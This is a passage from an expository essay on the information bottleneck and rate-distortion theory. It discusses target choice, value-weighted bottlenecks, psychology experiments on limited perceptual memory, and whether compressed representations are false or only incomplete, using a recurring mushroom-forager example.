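Galstyan, Tjalma and ten Wolde (2025), in *Intuitive dissection of the Gaussian information bottleneck method*, explain why the directions enter one at a time. The relevant information gained by adding rate to a direction depends only on how much relevant information the code has yet to capture there. Suppose perfect knowledge of one direction would give 2 bits about Y, and perfect knowledge of another would give 1 bit. The optimal code uses its entire rate on the more informative direction until only 1 bit remains to be captured there, which happens at a rate of 1.16 bits. Beyond that rate, both directions offer the same gain, so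 the code divides any additional rate evenly between them.

The Gaussian case makes the thresholds easy to understand, but most real data are not Gaussian. The Gaussian code is also always linear, so it cannot extract a relevant feature like the magnitude of X.

### Using the future as the target

Crutchfield and Ellison (2007) argue in *Optimal Causal Inference* that the future is a natural target for data arriving over time. X is then everything observed so far, Y is everything still to come, and T is the memory of X that a predictor uses to predict Y.

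Each second, a lamp either flashes or stays dark. It never flashes twice in a row, and after a dark second it flashes with probability 1/2. To predict it as well as possible, you need to remember only whether it has just flashed, because all histories that end in a flash give the same probabilities for the future, and so do all histories that end in darkness. These two groups of histories are called causal states. Two histories belong to the same causal state exactly when they give the same probabilities for every possible future.

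Causal states are the minimal sufficient statistic of the past for predicting the future. In *Information Bottlenecks, Causal States, and Statistical Relevance Bases*, Shalizi and Crutchfield (2000) connected them to the bottleneck in the simpler case where each output depends only on the current input. They identified causal states with the groups the bottleneck forms at unlimited β, and also with a construction that the philosopher Wesley Salmon published in 1971 to explain causation. Still and colleagues then proved that the past-future bottleneck recovers the causal states of a time series as the penalty on memory approaches zero. The penalty must stay above zero, because otherwise a predictor that stored the entire history would do equally well.

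Despite their name, causal states describe only what the past predicts. Knowing them doesn't tell you what would happen if someone unscrewed the lamp.

Remembering whether the lamp has just flashed takes 0.92 bits and gives only 0.25 bits about the future. Still and colleagues consider a signal that repeats 0011 forever, where remembering the position in the cycle takes 2 bits and gives 2 bits about the future. At β = 2, a bottleneck would keep the position in the cycle but discard whether the lamp had flashed, which only becomes worth keeping at a β of about 2.7. Shalizi and Crutchfield therefore recommend the bottleneck for practical compression and causal states for describing the structure of a process. They call both the linear trade-off and the value of β ad hoc choices.

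A physical system's future can often be predicted from only a few variables. Schmitt, Koch-Janusz and colleagues (2023), in *Information theory for dimensionality reduction in dynamical systems*, give the example of a steam engine. Describing its fluids particle by particle takes about 10²⁷ numbers, but pressure, temperature and a few other quantities are enough for most purposes. They take X to be a system's present state and Y its state some time later. They show that if some variables change much more slowly than the rest, a heavily compressed bottleneck selects the slow ones, because the present values of the fast ones no longer help predict the later state. The same method found meaningful variables in satellite films of the atmosphere and videos of bacterial colonies, where fast and slow processes are harder to separate.

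The future is the least arbitrary target available, but we still have to choose what to predict and how far ahead. Predicting tomorrow's air pressure at one weather station requires different information about the past than predicting the whole atmosphere, as does predicting the next minute rather than the next month. If the target is everything that will happen, the bottleneck produces something close to a general description of the world, whereas a representation built to predict one instrument's next reading may be of little use for anything else.

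### The target can contain too much

In the information bottleneck, the target variable Y replaces the distortion function in determining which information the representation should keep. A poor choice of Y leads to a poor representation, and the mathematics alone can't be used to detect the mistake.

A common problem is that the target carries more than its user wanted. Suppose each speaker in a collection of recordings reads a different text. Then the speaker's voice predicts the words, and a bottleneck with the transcript as its target will keep information about the voice. Chechik and Tishby recognized this difficulty early on. In *Extracting relevant structures with side information* (Chechik and Tishby, 2002), they note that it is often easier to specify what is irrelevant. Their solution is to add a second target Y⁻, which the code should avoid, to the intended target Y⁺:

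I(X;T) − β[I(T;Y⁺) − γI(T;Y⁻)]

The parameter γ sets how strongly to penalize information about Y⁻. In the example, Y⁻ would be the speaker's identity. The penalty helps when someone has noticed the unwanted pattern and has data that label it. It adds another human judgment about what matters.

### Bits and value

Even with the right target, the amount of information about Y can be a poor measure of how useful that information is. A disaster with probability 0.001 has an entropy of only 0.011 bits, so a representation that ignores it entirely loses at most that much. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, almost a hundred times as much.

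A rare event can also take few bits to record, so a bottleneck won't necessarily drop it. But it may do so when the warning signs are unreliable. Suppose Y records whether there is a flood today and how a coin lands. The source shows the coin's result exactly, but the only sign of a flood is a siren, which sounds before every flood and on 1% of all other days. Each bit of information about the coin requires one bit of rate. Because of the false alarms, each bit about the flood requires at least 11. At β = 5, the optimal code therefore records the coin perfectly and omits the siren, however many people the flood would kill.

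The same problem arises in a single decision about whether to eat a mushroom. As before, refusing a harmless mushroom has a loss of 1, and eating one that makes you ill has a loss of 10. Without any information, the forager should refuse every mushroom, for an average loss of 0.5. The two-group code gives 0.53 bits about illness but does not reduce this loss. Even in the safer group, one mushroom in ten causes illness, so the forager should still refuse, because eating has an expected loss of 1 and refusing has an expected loss of 0.9.

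A code that records only whether a mushroom is of the harmless type has a lower rate, 0.81 bits, and gives only 0.31 bits of information about illness. But it lets the forager eat a quarter of the mushrooms safely, which halves the average loss to 0.25. Knowing the exact type would not reduce the loss further. So moving from the two-group code to the full 2 bits adds only 0.11 bits of information about illness but provides the entire reduction in loss.

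Kamatsuka and Yoshida (2026), in *A Generalized Information Bottleneck Method*, build this kind of value into the bottleneck. They replace I(T;Y) with the expected value of sample information, a quantity from statistical decision theory:

(lowest expected loss without T) − (lowest expected loss with T)

For the forager, this is 0 for the two-group code and 0.25 for the code that singles out the harmless type. The rate is still I(X;T), so the method still penalizes every bit, but a bit now improves the objective only if it leads to better actions.

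The ordinary bottleneck is a special case. Suppose the decision is to assign a probability to every possible outcome, and the loss is log(1/p), where p is the probability assigned to the outcome that occurs. The lowest expected loss is H(Y) without the code and H(Y|T) with it, so the value of the code is I(T;Y). Mutual information is therefore the right measure for a forecaster with this scoring rule. Kamatsuka and Yoshida also draw on a more general result. For any measure of information that comes from a concave measure of uncertainty, averaged over the possible codes, there is some decision problem for which it is the expected value of sample information. Anyone who chooses such a measure therefore implicitly chooses a kind of decision too.

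The algorithm hardly changes. In each round it finds the best action a(t) for every code and then updates the encoder:

p(t|x) = p(t) exp(−β × expected loss of a(t) given x) / Z(x)

Like the original, it can stop at a local optimum, because the objective is still not convex in general. Kamatsuka and Yoshida tried it on a small example with three source values, three target values and two code values. At the same rate of about 0.36 bits, the code that maximized mutual information assigned one source value to its usual group 78% of the time, while the code that minimized squared error did so 94% of the time. The example confirms that the two measures can lead to different codes even when the source, target and rate are the same.

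The encoder formula is also the earlier rate-distortion solution, with the expected loss as the distortion. For the forager, the distortion of eating is 0, 2, 8 and 10 for the four types, and the distortion of refusing is 1, 0.8, 0.2 and 0. This table is easier to write than the one in the original theory, where someone had to judge directly how bad each response would be for each type of mushroom. Here the forager only has to judge how bad it is to fall ill or to miss a meal, and the distortions can then be calculated from the data on illness.

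This still requires knowing which decisions the representation will serve. If both mistakes were equally bad, the two-group code would be better, with 10% errors against 25% for the code that singles out the harmless type. Kolchinsky describes a condition that rules out such reversals, which statisticians call the Blackwell order. One summary is at least as good as another for every possible decision about Y if and only if adding noise to it or merging some of its values could reproduce the other summary's relation to Y. Neither of the forager's two codes meets this condition relative to the other, so neither is better in general. The exact type meets it relative to both. A forager who doesn't yet know what the mushrooms are for, and who wants to be sure of choosing as well as possible, would have to keep all four types apart.

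## Do human perception and memory keep what matters for the task?

A forager who fears poison and a forager who is starving should make different mistakes about the same mushrooms, even if each can keep only a quarter of a bit about them. Psychologists have looked for this kind of adjustment in people, using tones, colours and pictures of plants. To find out whether memory depends on the goal, an experimenter has to keep the stimuli the same and change the task or the consequences of mistakes. If people recall each object less accurately when they have more objects to remember, their memory is limited, but the limit might work in the same way whatever they are trying to do.

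### Modelling a person as a channel

To apply rate-distortion theory to a person, a psychologist treats perception or memory as a channel. The source X is the stimulus, and T is what the person remembers or answers. Building the model takes five steps:

1. Choose the stimulus probabilities p(x), either the true ones or the ones the person seems to expect.
2. Choose a loss d(x,t) for every way of mistaking one stimulus for another.
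3. Choose a capacity in bits.
4. Use the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm to find the encoder with the lowest average loss at that capacity.
5. Compare the encoder's errors with the person's, and adjust anything still free until the two match as closely as possible.

Sims, Jacobs and Knill (2012), in *An Ideal Observer Analysis of Visual Working Memory*, used rate-distortion theory to model visual working memory, which holds what you have just seen for a few seconds. Suppose that the sizes of objects follow a bell curve and that the loss is the squared error. With R bits per object, the typical error of the best code is the spread of the sizes divided by 2^R. Someone who uses 4 bits to remember one object's size will typically be off by a sixteenth of the spread. If they divide those bits equally among four objects, the typical error for each grows to half the spread.

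People recall each object less accurately when they have more objects to remember. Models that treat memory as noisy but unlimited can reproduce this only if the noise grows with the number of objects. Bates and Jacobs (2020), in *Efficient Data Compression in Perception and Perceptual Memory*, object that these models give no independent reason why the noise should grow. In the capacity model, accuracy declines because a fixed number of bits is divided among the objects. Estimates of that number range from about 2 to 4 bits for a simple feature such as colour or orientation.

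### Evidence for a limit

In an absolute identification task, listeners hear one of several numbered tones and give its number. As the set of tones grows, the information in their answers levels off at about 2.5 bits for pitch, enough to identify about six pitches without error. The limit is about 2.3 bits for loudness and 1.9 for the saltiness of water. People who can identify five high pitches or five low ones fail when all ten are mixed together, so poor hearing can't explain the limit. *Absolute Identification with Simple and Complex Stimuli* reports a similar effect for lines, where the psychological distance between lengths shrinks as people have more lengths to identify.

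Sims (2016), in *Rate-distortion theory and human perception*, applied the theory to absolute identification and visual working memory. The obvious loss for an identification task is 0 for the right answer and 1 for any wrong one. By that standard people were inefficient, because their answers carried more information about the stimulus than their error rate required. This is probably because people who misidentify a tone usually choose a neighbouring one. Keeping errors close to the right answer takes extra information, which is wasted if the loss treats all errors alike. Sims then tried a more flexible loss, in which each stimulus had its own adjustable anchor point, and the model matched people's answers almost perfectly. Perhaps people do mind near misses less, but a model with that many adjustable parameters might have matched almost any data.

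People should also use a limited memory better when they know what to expect. In *Adaptive allocation of human visual working memory capacity*, Bates, Lerch and colleagues (2019) showed 324 people online a picture of an artificial plant for two seconds and then, after a one-second gap, a second picture. Participants judged whether the two plants had the same leaf width. A quarter of them saw widths spread evenly over the whole range. The other three groups saw mostly narrow, mostly medium or mostly fairly wide leaves. With the same number of bits, a code for a small range can describe each width more finely, so these three groups should have done better than the first. They did, with 84%, 81% and 78% correct.

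Those plants might have been easier to compare. To check, Bates and colleagues selected trials from the evenly spread condition to match the mix of widths in each of the other groups. People got only 75%, 71% and 73% of these matched trials right. The groups also performed about equally at first and diverged early in training, which suggests that they learned what to expect. A single capacity of 2.26 bits was enough to model all four groups. But all the participants had the same task, so this result concerns how people fit a limited memory to the stimuli they expect, not to their goals.

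The same is true of *Optimal Attentional Allocation in the Presence of Capacity Constraints in Visual Search* (Bates and Jacobs, 2020). Eight striped patches appeared in a ring for 150 milliseconds. Forty people looked for one tilted patch among vertical ones, and 41 looked for two, which were always on opposite sides of the ring. Participants had to report where the targets were and which way they tilted. They got everything right on 79% of trials with one target and 60% with two.

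The simplest versions of both theories failed to predict this drop of about 20 points. Each condition had 16 equally likely displays, or 4 bits, so a model with only a capacity limit predicts the same accuracy in both. A model with noisy but unlimited vision predicts better accuracy with two targets, because an observer who knows that they lie opposite each other can correct many errors. Bates and Jacobs therefore added two parameters. One set how much location mattered relative to tilt, and the other allowed early vision to operate without the rule that the targets lie on opposite sides. Without that rule, there are 112 possible displays, so the same few bits have to cover far more cases. With these additions, the capacity model matched people's accuracy almost exactly, while the unlimited model still predicted better accuracy with two targets.

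This is reasonable evidence for a limit, though it took a second attempt to get it. The evidence from cued search, in which a signal marks the target's likely location, is weaker. Bates and Jacobs (2021), in *Optimal attentional allocation in the presence of capacity constraints*, reanalysed two such experiments that others had explained without a capacity limit. They found that a model with a limit could explain the results just as easily, so the data don't favour either explanation.

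### Does the cost of a mistake determine what people confuse?

A bird that falls ill after eating a butterfly should avoid similar butterflies, although no two look exactly alike. In 1987 the psychologist Roger Shepard proposed a universal law for this kind of generalization. The probability of treating two stimuli alike falls exponentially with the distance between them in "psychological space", a map on which similar stimuli lie close together. The law fits data from many senses and species, and researchers have since confirmed it for natural photographs with judgments from about 2,400 people.

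Sims (2018), in *Efficient coding explains the universal law of generalization in human perception*, derived the same curve from rate-distortion theory. Shepard had measured generalization between two stimuli, a and b, by

G = √[ p(b|a) p(a|b) / ( p(a|a) p(b|b) ) ]

where p(b|a) is the probability that someone presented with a will answer b. If people's answers follow the exponential solution, each probability on the right contains a response frequency and a normalizing factor Z. These all appear once above the line and once below it, so they cancel. If correct answers have no loss, and mistaking a for b is as bad as mistaking b for a, what remains is

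G = exp(−β d(a,b))

So if G is 1/2 for one pair of stimuli, it should be 1/4 for a pair that is twice as costly to confuse and 1/8 for a pair that is three times as costly. Shepard's law is the special case in which the cost of confusing two stimuli equals the distance between them in psychological space.

Sims tested the formula on nine published sets of identification data, which covered tastes, colours, consonants, musical timbres, line lengths, loudness, shapes, and two kinds of touch. The participants' losses were unknown, so Sims inferred them from the confusions. Plotted against these inferred losses, generalization followed an exponential curve almost exactly, with typical errors of about 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. This fit is less impressive than it looks, because the algebra above makes G exponential in any model of this kind once the losses have been adjusted to fit the confusions.

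Sims's other tests are harder to pass. One used a 1955 experiment in which people identified consonants through six levels of background noise. Noise should reduce how much information gets through without changing how bad it is to mistake one consonant for another. With these losses held constant, the theory predicts how steep the curve is at each noise level, with no further parameters to adjust. The measured slopes came close to the predictions. This supports the idea of a limited channel, but it doesn't show that the losses reflect anyone's goals, because the goal was the same throughout.

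Sims also ran a test without people, using the JPEG format for compressing photographs. JPEG's loss is known from its algorithm, which penalizes errors in coarse patterns more than errors in fine ones. Sims treated the pixel values before and after compression as stimuli and responses, and again found an exponential curve. This was a real prediction, because the loss came from the system's design rather than from its errors. But it also means that an exponential curve alone isn't evidence that a mind is pursuing a goal. The curve also has other explanations. *Measurement invariance explains the universal law of generalization for psychological perception* (Frank, 2018) derives it from a few properties that any perceptual scale must have. Shepard's own explanation was that animals infer which region of psychological space shares a consequence, such as being poisonous.

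### Can a free loss function explain anything?

The worry about inferred losses can be made precise. Take any table of answers p(t|x) in which every answer has some chance of occurring, however foolish the answers are, and define

d(x,t) = −(1/β) ln ( p(t|x) / p(t) )

Putting this loss into the exponential solution returns exactly the answers we started with, so those answers are optimal for that loss. Suppose a listener hears loud and quiet tones equally often and gives the wrong answer nine times out of ten. At β = 1, the listener is a perfectly efficient channel if the loss is 2.2 units higher for a correct answer than for an incorrect one. If any loss is allowed, no pattern of errors in a single condition can count against the theory.

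People often remember things as more typical of their category than they were. In their review, Bates and Jacobs show that an efficient code with low capacity produces this bias if the stimuli form two clusters. It also does so if the stimuli are spread evenly but confusing the two categories incurs a large loss, as with edible and poisonous plants. Someone who sees only the errors therefore cannot tell whether the distribution of stimuli or the losses caused them.

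One critic has called the framework a "metaphysics", without meaning it as an insult. In the critic's view, it resembles signal detection theory, which supplies concepts for describing experiments and ways to quantify them. Experiments can't refute a set of concepts, but the critic doubts that it makes sense to apply these ones to perception. Tree rings carry information about past rainfall only for a scientist who reads them, and it is unclear who would read the output of the perceptual system. The loss function also compares the stimulus with the person's perception of it, a comparison people can't make themselves because they have no separate access to the stimulus.

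I would not give these last two doubts much weight.

Mutual information depends only on how often stimuli and responses occur together, whether or not anybody reads them. Errors can also have consequences without anyone comparing the response with the stimulus. For example, a forager who mistakes a poisonous mushroom for an edible one falls ill.

The freedom to choose the loss function is a more serious problem, and the best reply is to fix the loss function in advance. An experimenter who pays people for some answers and fines them for others sets the cost of each mistake, and can check whether the errors change accordingly. This makes the theory testable. Bates and Jacobs recommend trying several loss functions if participants may have understood the task differently from the experimenter. That is sensible, but it also means that researchers can always blame a failed prediction on a loss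 function the experimenter didn't intend. Something like this happened in absolute identification, where people were inefficient under the obvious loss function and nearly perfect under a flexible one. The most convincing experiments therefore test predictions about how errors will change when only the goal changes.

### Same stimuli, different goals

Kornbrot ran an experiment of this kind in 1978. Participants judged the loudness of pure tones, winning points for correct answers and losing them for mistakes, and later exchanged the points for money. Each participant completed two conditions, one that penalized all errors equally and one that penalized overestimates more than underestimates. In the second condition, participants made fewer overestimates and more underestimates. Sims reanalysed the data and inferred losses that were symmetric under the equal penalties and clearly asymmetric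 under the unequal ones. A model with asymmetric losses also explained the unequal condition better than one that assumed symmetric distances between the tones.

The experimenter chose the direction of this change in advance, so the result could have contradicted the theory. However, Sims estimated the size of the losses from the answers rather than from the payment scheme. A simpler interpretation is that people heard the tones exactly as before and gave lower answers to be safe. The rate-distortion model covers everything between the tone and the answer, so it cannot be used to distinguish a change in hearing from a change in caution.

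Bates and colleagues measured memory more directly in a second experiment with 101 new participants. The plants now varied in both leaf width and leaf angle, with 11 steps of each, making 121 plants. Participants first learned to sort them into two fictional subspecies over 64 trials. Only leaf width determined the subspecies for 50 people, and only leaf angle for the other 51. Sorting trials then alternated at random with memory trials, in which people saw a plant and judged whether the next one was identical. The second plant could differ in width, angle or both. The memory task was the same for both groups, which differed only in the feature that mattered for sorting.

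People noticed changes in a feature more readily if they had needed it for sorting. A statistical model that included this effect fitted the answers better than one that did not (χ²(2) = 9.46, p = 0.009), and this comparison doesn't depend on rate-distortion theory. Bates and colleagues then fitted the theory to the same answers, with the losses as free parameters. They estimated a capacity of 4.16 bits for people who sorted by angle and 4.06 bits for those who sorted by width, while identifying one of the 121 plants exactly would take 6.9 bits. The two groups had nearly the same capacity but divided it differently between the features. Better memory for one feature came with worse memory for the other, as expected if both draw on the same limited store.

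The effect was modest: when the model was fitted to each person separately, the groups differed by about 0.43 standard deviations (t(99) = 2.15, p = 0.034). For people who sorted by angle, the model stretched differences in angle by a factor of about 1.25 relative to differences in width. For people who sorted by width, it weighted the two features nearly equally, apparently because angle is easier to notice in these plants. So they remembered angle about as well as width, even though angle was useless for sorting.

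Participants had good reason to keep some information about the feature they did not need for sorting. When a plant appeared, they did not yet know whether they would have to sort it or remember it, and the memory question could concern either feature. A good code would therefore keep both features but favour the one that is useful for both tasks. The experiment supports the idea that people shift capacity towards the feature relevant to their goal, but it gave them no reason to discard the other feature completely.

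Bates and Jacobs review several other working-memory experiments that changed the task. Yoo and colleagues showed people dots and indicated how likely each was to be tested. People remembered a dot's position more accurately when it was more likely to be tested. Fougnie and colleagues changed the scoring. Some participants had to recall the colour of one randomly chosen item, while others had to place every item in the correct half of the colour wheel. Those who needed a rough idea of every colour guessed less often but were less precise, as if they had spread their memory more evenly over the items. In both experiments, the researchers decided how much each kind of mistake mattered before seeing any answers.

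An experiment by Swan, Collins and Wyble addresses whether a task changes what people store or only how they answer. The researchers asked only about colour for the first half of the session, then asked about orientation without warning. On that surprise trial, participants remembered orientation less precisely and colour more precisely than on later trials. They did not know the question was coming, so they could not have been answering strategically. Their memory already favoured the feature that had been useful so far. This is the clearest sign in these experiments that a goal affects what people store.

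The capacity estimates also depend on which features an experiment tests. Bates and colleagues estimated 2.26 bits when they tested only leaf width and about 4.1 bits when they tested width and angle. They point out that the lower figure leaves out anything people remembered about untested features. No experiment can test every feature, so these figures are better read as the information measured in a particular task than as the size of a person's memory.

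### How neurons could implement the code

None of this requires the brain to run the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm, but a fairly simple circuit could do so. Jakob and Gershman (2023), in *Rate-distortion theory of neural coding and its implications for working memory*, describe a population of model neurons, each with a preferred stimulus t. The neurons inhibit one another, so they compete to respond, and each neuron's share of the firing is proportional to

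exp(−β d(x,t) + w(t))

This is the exponential solution again, with w(t) as the logarithm of the overall frequency p(t). In the circuit, w(t) is a neuron's excitability, which rises each time the neuron fires and otherwise drifts down, so it comes to reflect how often the neuron wins. The trade-off parameter β is the gain, or how strongly the neurons respond to differences between stimuli. Another rule raises the gain when the circuit transmits less information than its capacity and lowers it when the circuit transmits more.

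Jakob and Gershman fitted the model to one experiment on human memory and then applied it to others without changing the parameters. It reproduced the drop in precision as people hold more items in memory. It also reproduced people's better memory for an item that a cue marked as likely to be tested, because the cue gives errors on that item more weight in the average loss.

The capacity limits the average rate over time, so a circuit that rests between trials can transmit more while it is working. If it holds an item for one second and then rests for one second, it can run at twice its average rate while holding the item. Memory should therefore depend on the ratio of holding time to resting time. Consistent with this, people in an experiment on memory for colours did about equally well when both intervals were short and when both were long. Memory could even be better after a longer holding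 time if the rest was also longer. Jakob and Gershman also reanalysed recordings from the prefrontal cortex of monkeys remembering a location, and found that variations in performance tracked changes in neural gain.

The model explains how neurons could allocate a limited capacity. It explains less about goals, because Jakob and Gershman supply the loss themselves. They define it as a smooth function of the angle between the true and remembered stimulus and build it into the neurons' inputs. The model does not address how a brain would rewire those inputs when the task changes.

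Researchers can inspect such codes directly in artificial networks. In *The geometry of efficient codes*, D'Amato, Lancia and Pezzulo (2025) trained networks to compress small images and then redraw them. Each image contained an upper and a lower vertical bar, each in one of 13 positions, so recording both positions exactly takes 7.4 bits. With a capacity of about 14 bits, the network arranged the images in a square, with the position of one bar along each axis. With only 0.4 bits, the images formed only four clusters, at the corners of the square, and the network recorded little more than whether each bar was on the left or the right.

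D'Amato and colleagues then gave some networks an additional task, such as judging whether the upper bar was to the left of the lower one. At any given capacity, these networks redrew the same images less accurately than networks that only had to copy them, and accuracy was worst with four such tasks at once. However, these networks were trained with an explicit penalty on information, which nobody has to impose on a person. They illustrate how efficient compression would change a representation when a goal is added, which gives neuroscientists something specific to look for.

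### Codes without a particular task

Outside the laboratory, people often remember things before they know what they will need them for. Nagy, Török and Orbán (2020), in *Optimal forgetting*, suggest that a general model of the environment, learned from experience, then determines which losses from memory matter. The features worth keeping are those the model uses to explain what people see. The study tested this with a task in which chess players see a board for less than ten seconds and then reconstruct it from memory. Some boards come from real games, and others have shuffled pieces.

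Nagy and colleagues trained a network on real chess games and used it as a model of a player's memory. A code adapted to real games can describe a typical position briefly, but not a shuffled one. So experience should help mainly with recalling real positions, and their model accounts for the effects of expertise on recall. The network learned only which arrangements of pieces tend to occur, and winning played no part in its training. Some distortions that look like the result of a goal may therefore come from knowledge of what is common.

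Two studies used the information bottleneck and fixed the target in advance, which leaves much less room for adjustment than a freely chosen loss function. *Efficient compression in color naming and its evolution* (Zaslavsky, Kemp, Regier and Tishby, 2018) examined how languages divide up colours. X is the speaker's mental representation of a colour, T is the word the speaker chooses, and Y is the colour the listener must infer. A language with few colour words has a low rate but leaves the listener unsure of the shade. Across more than a hundred languages, naming systems came close to the best possible trade-off, and small changes in β explained much of the variation between them. The optimal systems also had blurred boundaries between colours, as real languages do.

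This is strong evidence of efficient compression, because the same target was used for every language and β was the main free parameter. It is weaker evidence that naming follows local needs, because the target was the ability to communicate colours in general and the study did not change what any community used its colour words for.

The other study, Palmer, Marre, Berry and Bialek's *Predictive information in a sensory population* (2015), measured how much information the retina carries about the future of what it sees. The researchers showed a moving bar to a salamander's retina and recorded the cells that send signals to the brain. The bar moved partly at random, which limited how well anything could predict its next position from its past. Nearly every cell belonged to some group whose activity carried close to the maximum possible information about where the bar would go. Such a retina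 keeps what matters for predicting motion, which helps an animal both hunt and escape.

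## Is a compressed representation false, or only incomplete?

A retina that keeps only what helps predict motion leaves out a great deal, but leaving something out is different from getting it wrong. A map of a wood could leave out the smaller paths. It could also show the edge of a ravine two metres closer than it is to keep walkers safe, or show one stream where there are two and lead them into the wrong valley.

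Compression can omit a distinction, bias a value because errors in one direction are worse, or misdescribe how the world is structured. Only omission leaves a representation incomplete without making it false.

### Coarse but calibrated

In the information bottleneck, each code t comes with a prediction about the target, p(y|t). The bottleneck equation for it weights each p(y|x) by p(t|x) p(x) / p(t). By Bayes' rule, this weight is p(x|t), the probability of the source value x given the code, so the equation becomes

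p(y|t) = Σ p(y|x) p(x|t)

The code depends on Y only through X, so this sum is the share of cases with code t in which Y takes the value y. The decoder is therefore calibrated. Outcomes to which it assigns a probability of 10%, for example, occur 10% of the time.

For example, the forager's code groups the two safer types of mushroom, which cause illness with probabilities 0 and 0.2, and predicts illness with probability 0.1 for both. This is too high for one type and too low for the other, but it is the best prediction for anyone who knows only the group. Similarly, a forecaster who announces a 10% chance of rain has said nothing false if the day stays dry.

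A code can be calibrated but useless. The forager's worst pairing assigns every mushroom a 50% chance of causing illness, which is correct on average but doesn't help the forager choose which mushrooms to eat.

Calibration also depends on the frequencies for which the code was built. Suppose the forager moves to a wood where the 0.2 type is three times as common as the harmless one. Now 15% of the safer group cause illness, but the old code still predicts 10%. A forager who distinguished all four types would still predict correctly. So omitting a distinction can cause errors in a new environment even if it caused none in the old one.

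### When the output is a response

Many decoders output a single value instead of probabilities, and the best value depends on the losses from different errors. Suppose the forager wants to jump over a stream and believes that it is about 100 cm wide, with a normal distribution of uncertainty (standard deviation 10 cm). Each centimetre of underestimation is nine times as bad as a centimetre of overestimation, because the forager gets wet if it jumps too short. Raising the estimate therefore reduces the expected loss until there is a 90% chance that the stream is narrower than the estimate, which happens at about 113 cm.

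113 cm is the best response for someone whose belief about the stream is centred on 100 cm, but as a belief it would be biased, since it is too high nine times out of ten. One could also mistake a response for a belief in the case of the forager, who refuses mushrooms with a 10% chance of causing illness because poisoning is ten times as bad as a missed meal. Anyone who took each refusal to mean "this one is poisonous" would think the forager was usually wrong.

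A single value can be inaccurate even if errors in both directions are equally bad. In *The Information-Processing Perspective on Categorization* (2024), the philosopher Manolo Martínez models a world of objects that form four clusters according to two features, such as length and weight. With 2 bits and squared error as the loss, the best code has one signal per cluster, and the decoder turns each signal into the centre of its cluster. For example, the decoder reconstructs an object with length 15 and weight 9 as 14 and 10. Those numbers are right on average but wrong for almost every object in the cluster, unless they are read as "roughly 14 and 10", in which case they are only coarse.

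A system that stores only its responses can't always adjust them correctly when the losses change. An estimate of 113 cm could come from a belief centred on 100 cm with an uncertainty of 10 cm, or from one centred on 106.5 cm with an uncertainty of 5 cm. If overestimates and underestimates became equally bad, the best estimates would be 100 cm and 106.5 cm respectively, but the system couldn't work out which to use from the stored number alone.

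### What is a representation about?

We can't tell whether a representation is false until we know what it represents. Suppose a warning light comes on when an engine is either too cold or too hot. If the light means "don't drive", it is correct in both cases, but if it means "too hot", it is wrong when the engine is too cold.

In one tradition, which goes back to the philosopher Fred Dretske, a signal carries information about a state of the world if it changes the probability of that state. For example, vervet monkeys have different alarm calls for leopards, eagles and snakes, and the leopard call raises the probability that a leopard is nearby. But if monkeys sometimes give this call when they see a dog in bad light, it also raises the probability that such a dog is nearby. If a signal represented everything it correlated with, the call would represent "leopard or dog in bad light", and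 calling at a dog would not be a mistake. Correlation alone therefore leaves little room for error, which is why many philosophers add a condition about what the signal is for.

Martínez (2019) proposes in *Representations are Rate-Distortion Sweet Spots* that representations belong to efficient codes. In his model, the world has ten properties, each present or absent, in two clusters of five. One property in each cluster is present half the time, and each of the other four matches it 95% of the time, much as fangs, scales and a forked tongue tend to occur together. Distortion is the share of properties the decoder gets wrong.

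Without any information, the decoder gets half of the properties wrong. Two bits, one for each cluster, reduce the error rate to about 4%, and removing the last 4% takes another 2.3 bits. Martínez uses the term "sweet spot" for a point like this, where further bits suddenly become much less useful. The best code at this point sets each bit by a majority vote among the cluster's properties, and the decoder then treats all five as present or all five as absent.

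On this theory, a signal is a representation if the rate-distortion curve has a sweet spot and the signal belongs to a code close to it. The curve for a coin toss has no sweet spot, so a signal that tracks the toss isn't a representation, however strongly it correlates with the coin. The curve for the ten-property world also has no sweet spot if the animal cares about only one of the properties. Whether a signal is a representation therefore depends on the losses as well as on the statistics of the world.

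The theory treats error only as distortion. If a snake lacks one of its cluster's five typical properties, the decoder still reconstructs it as a standard snake and gets that property wrong. If a stick has three of the five, the decoder reconstructs it as a snake too and gets two properties wrong. Most people would call the first output rough and the second false, but in the theory the only difference is that the second has more distortion.

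Martínez (2025), in *The information-processing perspective on representation*, adds the computational complexity of the encoder and decoder to the trade-off between rate and distortion. The best trade-offs among these three quantities form a surface, on which reducing one means increasing at least one of the others.

How easily information can be decoded also helps distinguish representation from correlation. Suppose we want to know where in the visual system the brain represents a car in view. By the data processing inequality, later stages cannot contain more information about the car than the retina does, so looking for the highest mutual information would lead us to the retina. Martínez says that later processing puts the information into a form that a simple decoder can read. Neuroscientists usually say that the brain represents the car explicitly once such a decoder can detect it.

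Martínez argues that efficient codes are hard to construct, so a system that comes close to the optimum has probably adapted to transmit information. But as the previous section showed, any pattern of responses is optimal for some loss function. Martínez recognizes this and uses the organism's biological goals to choose the loss function. This is reasonable, but we then need independent evidence of those goals before we can say how inaccurate a representation is. Complexity is also difficult to measure, and researchers rely on rough proxies such as the number of parameters.

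Limited complexity can also make a system misdescribe the world's structure. Suppose mushroom caps range evenly from 0 to 10 cm, and all caps wider than 5 cm cause illness and no others do. A system might record each width exactly but use a simple decoder that fits a straight line to the risk. The best-fitting line rises gradually instead of jumping at 5 cm, so it gives a 3 cm cap a 20% chance of causing illness when the true chance is zero. The error comes entirely from the decoder, since the representation contains everything needed for a correct prediction.

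### The argument that fitness beats truth

The cognitive scientist Donald Hoffman and colleagues believe that evolution leads perception to misdescribe the world on a much larger scale. They compare perception to a computer desktop, whose icons are useful partly because they hide what happens inside the machine. Under their "interface theory", even space and time may be features of the interface rather than of the world.

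Their argument begins with payoffs that do not simply rise or fall with the amount of a resource. For example, both too little and too much water are deadly. Martínez reconstructs their simplest model in *Usefulness Drives Representations to Truth* (2019). An organism chooses among three resources, each with an amount between 0 and 1. It perceives each amount as one of four colours and always picks the resource with the highest-ranked colour.

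If the payoff equals the amount, the best code preserves the order of the amounts and earns 0.74 on average. If the payoff follows a bell curve that peaks at an amount of 0.5, the best order-preserving code earns 0.48, while a code that gives the top colour to amounts near the peak, and each lower colour to a pair of bands on either side, earns 0.67. The colours in this second code show which resource has the higher payoff, but not which is larger.

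Some of this gap comes from the rule that the organism always chooses the top colour. An order-preserving code has to give that colour to the largest amounts, even if those amounts are worthless. An organism that could learn to prefer a middle colour would lose less.

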